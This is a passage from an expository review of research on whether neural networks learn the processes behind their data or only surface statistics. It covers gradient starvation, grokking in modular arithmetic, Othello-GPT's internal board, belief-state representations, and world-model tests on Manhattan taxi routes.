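The same pattern appears in language models. Belrose and colleagues used Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights and published copies from many points in training. They generated two kinds of nonsense text, one in which each token appeared with its usual frequency and one in which each token depended only on the token before it. The models' loss on this text fell to a first low point between steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,024. This suggests that language models briefly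 predict text rather like a table of token-pair frequencies early in training.

After step 1,024, the loss on the nonsense fell again, and in the larger models it ended below its first low point. Belrose and colleagues think these models had learned to infer a text's statistics from its earlier part. At about the same point in training, the largest model's loss began to decrease over the course of a text, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

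None of these experiments shows that a network eventually learns the process that generated its data. The frequencies of four-token sequences are surface statistics, just like the frequencies of pairs, so a network could learn statistics of ever higher order without representing the process behind them.

### Easy features can block harder ones

Cross-entropy loss produces the largest gradients on examples that a network gets wrong, and this can stop learning early. For two classes, the slope of the loss with respect to the network's score for the right class is 1 − p in size, where p is the probability that the network gives to that class. The slope is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.99, so an example that the network already classifies with confidence produces a gradient only a fiftieth as large as one on which it is undecided. Once an easy feature has made the network confident about most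 examples, those examples contribute almost nothing toward learning a harder feature, even one that predicts the label just as well. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for a case in which frequent features slow the learning of rare ones.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give a formal definition. Let s₁ be the strength of feature 1 in the training data, and z₂ the network's response to feature 2 at the end of training. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

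dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0,

so that strengthening feature 1 weakens the response to feature 2. They prove that this happens if feature 1 is the stronger of the two and the features overlap slightly in the training examples. The proof covers two classes and very wide networks whose outputs change almost linearly with their weights.

They also observed the effect in an ordinary small network that had to separate two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line just fitted between the classes, the network ignored one of the coordinates. This didn't change when they trained the network for longer, used a different optimizer, or added weight decay, a form of regularization that shrinks all the weights a little at every step.

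Pezeshki and colleagues borrow a thought experiment to show how gradient starvation could keep a network from learning a process. A chess book marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network that follows the arrows makes no errors on the book, so training does not push it to learn chess, even though the book contains everything it would need to do so.

Their test with coloured digits is less convincing as evidence of starvation. The network had to classify digits as low or high, and colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images. It scored 91.1% in training but 23.7% on test images in which colour usually indicated the wrong class. However, a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the shape of the digit matched the label only 75% of the time. Even an ideal predictor of the training data with full access to both features would follow colour whenever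 the two disagreed.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by making the harder feature at least as predictive as the easy one. In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Several large image classifiers learned to rely entirely on the digit. Swapping the vehicles between images didn't affect their answers, but swapping the digits lowered their accuracy to chance. A network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn.

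In another experiment, Shah and colleagues trained networks to classify lists of 50 numbers. One number predicted the label correctly 95% of the time with a single cut-off. Each of the other 49 predicted it perfectly, but only with six cut-offs, because the two classes alternated along its range. Networks trained without the easy number learned to use the others and reached 100% accuracy on new data. Networks trained with the easy number used only that number and reached about 95%, even after the researchers searched for the best training settings. These networks still fitted 98% to almost 100% of their training examples, so they must have memorized most of the exceptions to the easy number's rule instead of learning a rule without exceptions.

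Such results depend on data built to have one easy feature and several hard ones. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier work used partly artificial datasets because features are easier to define there. In natural data, the separate features are often unclear. They also prove a version of these results for networks with one hidden layer. Pezeshki and colleagues also point out that starvation can be useful when the easy feature holds in the test data as well, because ignoring weaker features can keep a network from fitting chance patterns in the training set.

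### From memorizing to the rule

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported networks that discovered the rule behind their training data after memorizing all of it, so low training loss does not always end learning. The networks were small transformers trained on tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97, where only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts. Each number was a separate symbol with no visible relation to the others. Each network trained on part of a table and had to fill in the rest.

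In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the division table. It reached nearly perfect accuracy on that half in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved for the first 100,000 steps but was nearly perfect after about a million. They called this delayed jump grokking.

The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. In a task about combining permutations, with 25% to 30% of the table in training, removing another 1% raised the typical time to success by 40% to 50%. With much more data, accuracy on training and unseen examples rose more or less together. Weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed, compared with most other changes to the training. The networks failed to learn some rules, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, and only memorized the training examples even when these made up 95% of the table.

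### How a network adds on a circle

High accuracy on unseen entries suggests that a network has learned a rule, but does not show what it computes. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked this out in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* for a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs in addition modulo 113. The network turned numbers into angles and added the angles, as one adds hours on a clock.

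On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are 0 and −1 for 270° and about −0.87 and 0.5 for 150°. Standard identities give the cosine and sine of the sum:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = 0.87

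These are the cosine and sine of 60°. The network then scores every possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The correct answer, 2, scores 1, the neighbouring hours 1 and 3 score about 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

For numbers modulo p, the score is

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which is highest when c is the remainder of a + b. The whole number k, called the frequency, is the number of times the numbers 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle. With k = 1 and p = 113, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, so a small error could change the result. The network avoided this by adding up the scores for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

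Nanda and colleagues tested this account with interventions. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, and replacing the scores with this weighted sum lowered the test loss. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. So the network contained a representation of the sum, and its answers depended on it. The evidence is unusually complete because the researchers could follow the calculation from input to output.

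### The rule forms before accuracy jumps

Nanda and colleagues knew the finished calculation, so they could look for its parts earlier in training, using two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the network's output, so it falls as the rule becomes able to give the right answers by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the five frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network relies more on the rule, even for pairs it has already memorized.

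For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network only memorized. From then until about pass 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary loss on training and test pairs hardly changed. The network was building the rule while its test results still looked like pure memorization. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, it lost most of what it had memorized, and its test loss did not drop suddenly until then.

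Whether this network "has learned addition" therefore depends on when and how it is tested. After 1,400 passes, it has not. After 9,000, a test on unseen pairs would still suggest that it has not, but examining its internal calculation would show the rule largely in place. After 14,000, both tests indicate that it has. The two measures can explain a jump afterwards but can't predict when one will happen, because they require the final frequencies, which the researchers learned from the finished network.

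Nanda and colleagues think weight decay drove the change. Once the training loss is close to zero, training mainly shrinks the weights. The rule fits the training pairs with smaller weights than the memorized answers do, so the network gradually shifts to the rule. In their experiments, less weight decay delayed the jump, and networks trained without any regularization did not grok. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also treats grokking as a competition between a memorizing and a generalizing circuit, where a circuit is a part of the network that carries out one calculation.

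Shah and colleagues also varied the strength of weight decay in their experiments on easy features, but it did not have the same effect there. One likely reason is that modular addition has no easy feature. Every answer appears exactly once in each row and each column of the full table, so knowing only one of the two numbers doesn't help predict the answer. As with XOR, the lowest-order useful statistic involves both numbers and the answer, which leaves the network little to learn besides individual pairs and the rule.

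### Other causes and other algorithms

Grokking does not always require weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their run with division, and *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which networks grokked while their weights were growing. The contrast with Nanda and colleagues' networks may come partly from the length of training, since the division run lasted up to a million steps, compared with 40,000 in Nanda and colleagues' main experiment. It may also come from the randomness of training on a small sample of the data at each step, which Power and colleagues found helpful and Nanda and colleagues avoided by using all their training data at every step.

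A delay also doesn't prove that a network has found a rule. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed grokking in linear regression, which has no internal layers where a circuit could form. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and removed it from tasks like modular addition. They trace the delay to the size of the weights, because weights of many sizes can fit the training data but only a narrower range does well on test data. The evidence that Nanda and colleagues' network learned addition therefore comes more from the calculation they found inside it than from the shape of its accuracy curve.

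Networks can also learn different methods for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed, both trained on addition modulo 59. The standard transformer added angles as described above, a method they call the Clock algorithm. The other averaged the positions of the two numbers on the circle, a method they call the Pizza algorithm. On the 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 9 and 5 lies at an angle of 210°, and doubling this gives 420°, which is 2 o'clock again. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only needs to identify the line.

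This method fails for numbers opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The network used several circles with different frequencies, which compensated for this. It was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the architecture influences which algorithm a network finds. The Clock requires multiplication, which ordinary attention can do, while the Pizza requires only absolute values, which ReLUs can easily compute.

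McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one method. They compare it to finding a number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, only 10 fits both. In the networks, each frequency favours a group of nearby answers on its own circle, and the right answer is the one in every group. Whether the networks have learned one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the description includes. Either way, the network places numbers on circles and computes their sum, so the difference matters little to the question of whether networks learn rules or surface statistics.

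Researchers can easily miss such a rule by looking for it in the wrong form. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that networks trained on modular multiplication turn it into addition and then add angles as before. For example, modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The networks' method had seemed much messier because all frequencies are present when the numbers are arranged by size. Only a few remain when the numbers are arranged by their exponents. The method also appears outside transformers that output symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features of the same kind in an image generator that learned to draw the answer.

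All these tasks are small and finite. Every unseen pair combines two numbers that appear many times in the training data, and no input lies outside the table. The answers contain no noise, and the network trains on the same examples thousands of times. The experiments show that gradient training can find an exact rule, but not that it usually does when the data are varied and the easy statistics are useful.

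### Grokking in a large language model

Language models are usually trained on most of their text only about once, so they have less opportunity to memorize an example and learn the rule later. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for a similar transition in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights. They took ten copies of the model from different points in its training and measured each copy's loss on training texts about mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. They counted a text as memorized once its loss was low and stayed low. They then briefly trained each copy to follow instructions and tested it on standard questions from the same four areas.

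Scores on the test questions typically began to improve steadily only after the model had memorized many of the texts. Mathematics and code required more memorized texts than the other two areas. When Li, Fan and Zhou matched groups of texts with similar test questions, the delay between memorization and improvement was longer for texts that the model had memorized later. They call this local grokking because different kinds of data go through it at different times.

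OLMoE's internal processing also kept changing after the loss on a text had settled. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer sends a token to a few of its many subnetworks. The routes tokens took were at first specific to each text and later became more alike across texts. This is consistent with a shift from separate memories to shared calculations, but it does not show what the subnetworks compute. Nobody has identified a rule inside OLMoE comparable to the addition of angles.

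"Memorized" also means something weaker here than in the addition experiments. When a model sees most of its training data only once, its loss on a text can be low before it has ever seen that text, and Li, Fan and Zhou acknowledge that others might already count this as generalization. They measure the delay between low loss on one kind of text and correct answers on a different task, so the delay could partly reflect that the questions are harder. They also grouped questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, which by itself produces some of the jump in each group's accuracy at that time. The differences in timing between areas are better evidence. If they hold up in other models, a language model may, at a given point in training, have general methods for some kinds of text while still relying on narrower correlations for others.

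## Reading hidden states from inside trained networks

Loss curves and test scores show when a network's predictions improve, but not what its activations represent. Researchers therefore train networks on artificial data whose true hidden state they can calculate, then look for that state in the activations. Othello-GPT is the best-known example. In later work on simple random processes, researchers predicted how the activations would be arranged before examining them.

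### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello starts with four discs in the centre of a 64-square board, and black and white take turns adding one. A new disc must enclose an unbroken line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, along a row, column or diagonal. The enclosed discs then change colour. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that one move can flip discs in several directions at once, so it is hard to work out from a list of moves which colour is on a given square late in the game.

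Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in Othello from the moves so far. Each square was an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show which squares were neighbours, and the network never received the board or the rules. They trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the first copy's top-rated move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship copy and 93.29% for an untrained network.

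Memorized games cannot explain this accuracy. Black has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games, leaving out every game that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games. On games missing from its training data, only 0.02% of this copy's predictions were illegal.

To look for the board, they trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time in every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% error on an untrained network. A more flexible probe, with a middle layer, was wrong only 1.7% of the time in the best layer, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network. This comparison matters because even random weights preserve some information about the moves, and a flexible probe could in principle learn to compute the board from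 that information. The large gap suggests that the trained network had already done most of this computation.

Next, Li and colleagues changed the encoded board. They picked a square, say one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations for the latest move until the probe classified the disc as black. Then they let the next layer run and repeated the adjustment in every remaining layer. Editing only one layer was unlikely to work, because later layers also draw on activations for earlier moves, which still encoded the original board.

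Changing a disc changes which moves are legal. If the altered board had ten legal moves, the researchers took the ten moves that the network now rated most likely, and counted as errors the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The edits lowered the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12 over 1,000 altered boards and, in a second test, from 2.59 to 0.06 over 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce.

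### Why the edits matter more than the readout

The moves determine the board, so a successful probe shows only that the activations contain the board in a form the probe can extract. Later layers might not use it. The edits test whether they do, because they changed the encoded board but not the list of moves. If the later layers had relied on correlations between moves, they should have kept predicting the moves that were legal on the real board.

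The impossible boards are stronger evidence because no sequence of moves leads to them, so the training data contain no statistics about what follows them. Kenneth Li, in an essay in The Gradient, compares this to testing chess players on positions that cannot arise in normal chess. A network that had only stored which moves tend to follow which sequences would have no basis for predicting moves on these boards, yet Othello-GPT's predictions fitted them even better than the possible ones. Its later layers could still be applying local rules, but those rules would have to take the encoded board as their input.

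Li and colleagues also used edits to measure which squares affect a prediction, changing one square at a time and recording how far the probability of a given move fell. In the copy trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the championship copy, many other squares also mattered, which makes sense because expert players choose among legal moves for strategic reasons. The two copies had the same architecture and learned the same game, so the difference must come from the data.

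### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe could read the board from the same network if each disc was labelled "mine" when it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" when it belonged to the opponent. This probe was right 99.6% of the time in the best layer, compared with 75% for a linear probe for black and white. The earlier linear probes had failed because they used the wrong labels, though their failure had seemed to show that the network stored the board in a complicated form.

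The relative labels suit the task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when the board is described from the mover's side. They also explain why the earlier probes failed. A disc's colour is the XOR of whether it belongs to the player about to move and whether that player is black. A linear probe cannot compute an XOR, so the probes could not recover the colours even though the activations contained both facts.

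*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows that the 75% meant little. Garg built a predictor that knows who placed each disc and when, but never flips any. It identified the colours with 80% accuracy, which Garg calls the floor. A linear probe for colours scored 74%, below that floor. For "mine" and "yours", the floor was 81% and a linear probe scored 99%.

Garg's measure of how much a probe adds is the share of the headroom that it recovers,

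(s − f) / (c − f),

where s is the probe's score, f is the floor, and c is the ceiling, the best score possible with the full input. The ceiling for Othello is 1 because the moves determine the board. A flexible probe for colours scored 0.89 in Garg's tests and so recovered (0.89 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80), or 45%, of the headroom. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" recovered 92%. This is much better evidence for a board than the raw accuracies, because the headroom here consists only of what flipping adds.

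The linear form also made editing easier. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers to the activations in each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about as many as the earlier, more elaborate method left. They also found that the network encodes which discs the latest move flipped. When they removed this signal for one disc, the predictions shifted towards the board on which that disc had not flipped, and the average number of errors relative to that board fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

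### A board computed from many local rules

These results show that the network computes a board, but not how. Othello-GPT cannot update the board move by move through a whole game, as a person would. To update the previous board, a layer needs that board as input, so a lower layer must already have completed it. The network's eight layers allow at most eight updates in a row, while a game can last 60 moves. Othello-GPT has to work out much of the board from the whole list of moves at once.

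In 2024, researchers examined individual units in OthelloGPT and concluded that it probably computes the state of the board with many independent local rules, though they could not exclude a compact algorithm alongside them. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these rules. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a unit in an early layer shifts the network's encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards that player owning them. The four squares lie in a line, so the move has often captured the discs on B4 and C4 by enclosing them between A4 and the player's disc on D4. But the move may have been legal because it captured discs along a diagonal instead, and then the rule can assign discs in row 4 to the wrong player, a mistake that other rules have to outweigh. The accuracy of Nanda and colleagues' probe rose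 from 91% through most of the network, as one would expect if later layers correct earlier ones.

Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each unit, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In one of the later layers, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activation for each of 913 of the 2,048 units. A unit that depends on five conditions may not fit such a small tree, so the number of rule-like units could be higher.

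They also tested whether the network uses these units. For each square, they switched off the units associated with one line that can make a move there legal. Outside the central 16 squares, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that line made it legal, and in 8% of positions where a different line did. So the units do roughly what the trees describe. But in about two thirds of the positions where that line made the move legal, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so something else must also support it. Singh and colleagues mention one candidate, a 2025 finding of circuits that carry changes of ownership across the board from one move to the next and do not work by local rules.

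### Boards that do not depend on one set of rules or names

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on mixtures of ordinary Othello and variants of it. One variant flips only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line. Another removes enclosed discs from the board and allows any move next to a disc of one's own. Using the directions that encode "mine" and "yours" in one game to edit the network's internal board in the other worked almost as well as using that game's own directions. This suggests that the networks did not keep a separate board for each game.

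In another mixture, the two games had the same rules, but the second used scrambled names for the squares. The directions that encoded the two boards had a similarity of only 0.03, where 1 means identical. After a rotation of the activations, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions put through the same procedure. Chawla and colleagues then gave the network ordinary games, applied a single rotation to its activations partway through the network, and obtained almost perfect predictions for the corresponding scrambled games. This worked in every layer except the last.

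Rules about particular input symbols could not transfer in this way, so whatever the network shares between the two games must concern squares and discs. It could still be a large set of local rules, because two games with the same structure can share these rules as easily as they can share a compact algorithm.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model, including Llama-2 and Mistral, on Othello. After training on the full set of random games, all seven made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time. Without using paired activations, they also found linear maps that matched one model's activations to another's, with an accuracy of up to 99% in some cases. They consider this stronger evidence than probing that the models represent the board. That seems doubtful, since models trained on the same games could also resemble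 one another by storing the same statistics. Another reason for caution is that the error rate rose to between 3% and 6% when the models had to produce two moves in a row, far more than independent errors at the single-move rate would produce.

### Does a board computed by heuristics count as a world model?

Othello-GPT has a world model under the definition that Chawla and colleagues adopt, even if it computes the board with heuristics. They use the term for any internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of the process behind the data, and they distinguish it from a simulator, which computes the next state from the present one. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) takes the model to cover more, namely how the board changes from move to move and the rule for legal moves, and concludes that Othello-GPT has learned a hidden internal model of both.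 The heuristics matter more under this broader description, because a network could represent most boards correctly and still have only an approximate version of the rules that produce them.

To predict legal Othello moves from a board, a network has to check for patterns made up of an empty square, a line of opposing discs next to it, and a disc of the player's own at the far end. The 60 playable squares have 960 such patterns, and a move is legal exactly when at least one of its patterns is present. A network that checks all 960 applies the rule without error, even if it uses hundreds of separate units. Calling these units heuristics is misleading, since a compact program would make the same checks in a loop.

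The rule about A4 is wrong in some positions and depends on other rules that happen to correct it. If the network computes the whole board from the moves this way, it represents the state accurately in most games but only approximates how the state changes. We would then expect more errors in long games, which have more flips. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves grew as the game went on, reaching 7.1% at move 58. This is a stricter test than checking whether the most likely move is legal. The increase is consistent with an approximate update, although other explanations are possible.

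The network encodes information about the rules as well as the state of the board. Cao and colleagues inserted illegal moves into games and trained linear probes on the activations that followed. The probes accurately separated legal from illegal moves and distinguished three kinds of illegal move: those to an occupied square, those that enclosed nothing, and those that would have been legal for the other player. These results apply to the copy trained on random games. The copy trained on championship games seems to have a less consistent board. In tests by Vafa and colleagues, it accepted a move after one opening but rejected the same move after another opening that led to the same position.

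Othello-GPT has a world model in the sense that matters for the original question, because it represents unobserved states and its predictions depend on them. It is less clear that it has learned the process itself, because nobody has shown that it would still compute the board correctly in games unlike those it was trained on.

### A fractal of belief states

In Othello, the moves determine the hidden state exactly. For processes whose state stays uncertain, the theory gives the belief state an ideal predictor would have after every possible input, so researchers can calculate in advance what the activations should look like.

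Shai and colleagues tested this in a 2024 study with a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits three symbols. A belief about the hidden state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Each symbol updates the belief by a formula that maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy inside itself. After one symbol, the possible beliefs lie in three such copies, one for each symbol. After two symbols, they lie in nine still smaller copies, and so on. Together, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern whose parts resemble the whole.

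The researchers trained a transformer to predict the next symbol and recorded the 64 activations in its final layer for every possible input. They then found the weighted sums of these activations that best matched the three probabilities. When plotted, these sums formed the predicted fractal.

A fitting procedure that combines 64 numbers might find a fractal where there is none. But sums fitted on 20% of the inputs also produced the fractal when applied to the other 80%. When the fractal's points were assigned to the wrong inputs, the fit failed and placed every input near the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so it does not come from the architecture alone.

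Mess3 is a weak test in one respect, because the belief can be worked out from the correct probabilities for the next symbol, as it could for the two-state process. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then their XOR. An observer who does not know where in the cycle the sequence began can arrive at 36 different beliefs, and many of these give the same probabilities for the next symbol.

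The transformer still represented these beliefs differently. The distances between beliefs in the network's activations matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, while the distances between next-symbol predictions gave an R² of only 0.31. The researchers had to combine activations from all layers to read the beliefs, because the final layer alone did not contain them in readable form. This makes sense because the final layer only has to produce the next prediction. Next-token training can therefore lead a network to represent information about the more distant future, at least for processes this small. The evidence comes only from readouts, so the case that the network uses these beliefs is weaker than the corresponding case for Othello-GPT.

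### Five hidden processes in one stream

Real data usually come from many things changing at once. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, studied how a network represents several hidden processes together. They ran five small processes side by side and combined each set of five outputs into one of 432 symbols. The network received only these symbols, and nothing in a symbol such as 347 showed that it stood for a combination of five outputs.

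Each process has three latent states, so two numbers describe the belief about it. A network can keep a separate belief about each of the five processes, which takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, or one joint belief about all combinations of their states, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. If the processes are independent, both forms give the same predictions and therefore the same loss.

The trained transformers used the separate form. Their activations at first varied in about 100 dimensions, but by the end of training 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation. The joint form would have needed 135. Each process had its own set of directions, almost at right angles to those of the others. Lack of space does not explain this, because the result was similar in networks with 480 activations per token, more than enough for the joint form. Under Zhang and colleagues' theorem, the networks could have stored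 any other invertible recoding of the hidden variables.

Shai and colleagues then changed the data so that a network would predict less well if it kept its beliefs about the five processes separate. With a fixed probability, they replaced each symbol with a random one. An observer cannot tell which symbols are random, but if the output of one process looks implausible, the whole symbol is more likely to be random, so the other four outputs deserve less weight too. The best beliefs about the five processes therefore depend on one another.

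The networks still found the separate form first, reaching about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps at every noise level. With little noise they stayed there, but with more noise they later used more dimensions and predicted better. Shai and colleagues interpret this as an inductive bias towards splitting the world into parts. It may also be another case of networks learning simple statistics first, because five separate beliefs probably capture most of the available reduction in loss, and the connections between them add a smaller amount later. The two explanations are hard to tell apart here, but either way the finding contrasts with evidence of fractured representations in some image-generating networks, where one concept is split into unrelated pieces.

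Counting dimensions by variation can miss information that accounts for little of the variation but still affects predictions. Recurrent networks, an older design, also fit the pattern less neatly. They were closer to the separate form than to the joint one, but in larger ones the variation spread more gradually over many dimensions.

### The same loss with a different organization

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) shows more directly that the architecture affects how a network represents a state. Its walkers move up, down, left or right on a grid and must reach a fixed endpoint after 20 steps. The state is the walker's position and the time. Networks were trained on the first eight moves of each walk in three versions of the task: one with a single endpoint, one with two possible endpoints and one with obstacles.

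The transformers reached the lowest possible loss, and the researchers could trace how their first layer computes the state. It represents left and right as opposite directions, and likewise up and down. Attention then averages all the moves so far almost evenly. After right, right, up and left, the walker is one step to the right and one step up, so the average is a quarter of a step right and a quarter of a step up. The layer combines this average with a signal for the time, and the two together determine the position. Three numbers, the horizontal and vertical averages and the logarithm of the time, accounted for 86% to 99% of the variation in the activations at this stage.

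As with the walker on five positions, the position is close to a weighted sum of the input, so a successful linear probe would be weak evidence here. Following the calculation step by step gives much stronger evidence. It also rules out the possibility that the network memorized the walks, which would otherwise be a serious concern because there are only 65,536 sequences of eight moves.

The transformers kept more of the state than they needed to predict the next move. At three positions, the obstacles allow the walker to move only up or down, with equal probability. A network trained only to predict the next move could represent these positions identically, but the first layer kept them distinct. The first layer's representation was also nearly the same whether the walker had one endpoint or two, and only later layers adapted it to each version's predictions.

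The researchers then trained 60 recurrent networks on the same walks. These reached the same minimal loss, and linear probes could read the position and time from their activations. But the state accounted for only part of the variation in the activations, which contained substantial other information at every stage of the computation. Two networks can therefore make the same predictions from the same state but represent it differently. The study did not test either kind of network on longer walks or under any other distribution shift, so it is still unknown whether this difference affects their behaviour.

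### What probes can miss

Most of this evidence starts with a probe, and a probe's score depends on more than the network. A flexible probe can learn to do the calculation itself, and even a linear one can exploit obvious clues in the input. Garg examined probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of the chatbot Llama-2-Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier that used only words and letter sequences from the conversations reached 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-played to reveal these traits, so the probes' success is almost no evidence of what the chatbot represents.

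The same check can also strengthen a claim. Other researchers had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers were right 97% of the time when tested on statements about Spanish translations. A classifier based on wording alone was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. The probes must have found a similarity between the two kinds of statement inside the network that is absent from their wording.

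A drop in a probe's score can also mislead, because it doesn't always mean the representation has broken down. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of simulated scientific studies, which requires estimating how much the studies truly differ. Under a distribution shift, a probe's R² for a quantity that depends on this estimate fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The best possible score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information. The probe recovered 78% of the headroom before the shift and 82% after it.

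Researchers also have to know what to look for. Linear probes at first seemed to show that Othello-GPT did not represent the board linearly, because Li and colleagues had described the board by colour. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that computes gravity and stores the square of the distance between two objects, since the formula uses the square. To a researcher looking for the distance itself, the network would seem to encode it in a complicated way. A failed probe therefore shows only that the network does not store one particular description in one particular form.

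Methods that need no labels could reduce this dependence, but so far they are much weaker. Cao and colleagues tried to detect illegal Othello moves from how much the activations shift between one move and the next. Given one illegal and one legal move, their measure ranked the illegal one higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their best variant, which first split the activations into many rarely active components, reached about 75%.

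Finally, a probe cannot show that the network uses the information the probe finds, and edits only partly solve this problem. To change Othello-GPT's predictions reliably, researchers edit several layers at once, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that this may affect the network more strongly than its own signals do. Even when an edit works, the network may have other ways to reach the same answer. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues found positions where the correct legal moves appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and these became more common towards the end. Most empty squares are legal moves by then, so simpler rules may be enough. Yet when they edited the network's representation of the board in such late positions, the average number of errors still fell from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may have two methods for the end of the game, and editing only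 the board would have revealed just one.

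## Testing what a trained network carries over to new tasks

A network that has learned the process behind its data should be able to use that knowledge when the task changes. The best-known tests come from two studies led by Keyon Vafa, the first on taxi routes and the second mainly on planetary orbits. In both, networks that predicted their training data almost perfectly did badly once the researchers changed the task. Replies from 2026 found an accurate street map inside one of the taxi networks, and gravitational forces inside networks trained on a simpler set of orbits. They explain only some of the failures.

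### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan. Each training record contained a starting point, a destination and the moves between them, such as N, E or SW, but not the intersections along the way. The training data did not include the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The starting points and destinations came from real taxi rides, and the researchers filled in the routes using shortest paths, shortest paths with randomly altered distances to imitate traffic, or random walks.

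All three kinds of training produced networks that gave valid directions for 96% to 99% of new pairs of points. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Vafa and colleagues then added detours by replacing some of the networks' moves with other legal ones, without changing the streets or making the destination unreachable. When they replaced 1% of moves at random, only 69% of the shortest-path network's routes were still valid, and at 10% only 8% were. The network trained on random walks still gave valid routes 97% of the time with half of its moves replaced, and 74% with three quarters replaced.

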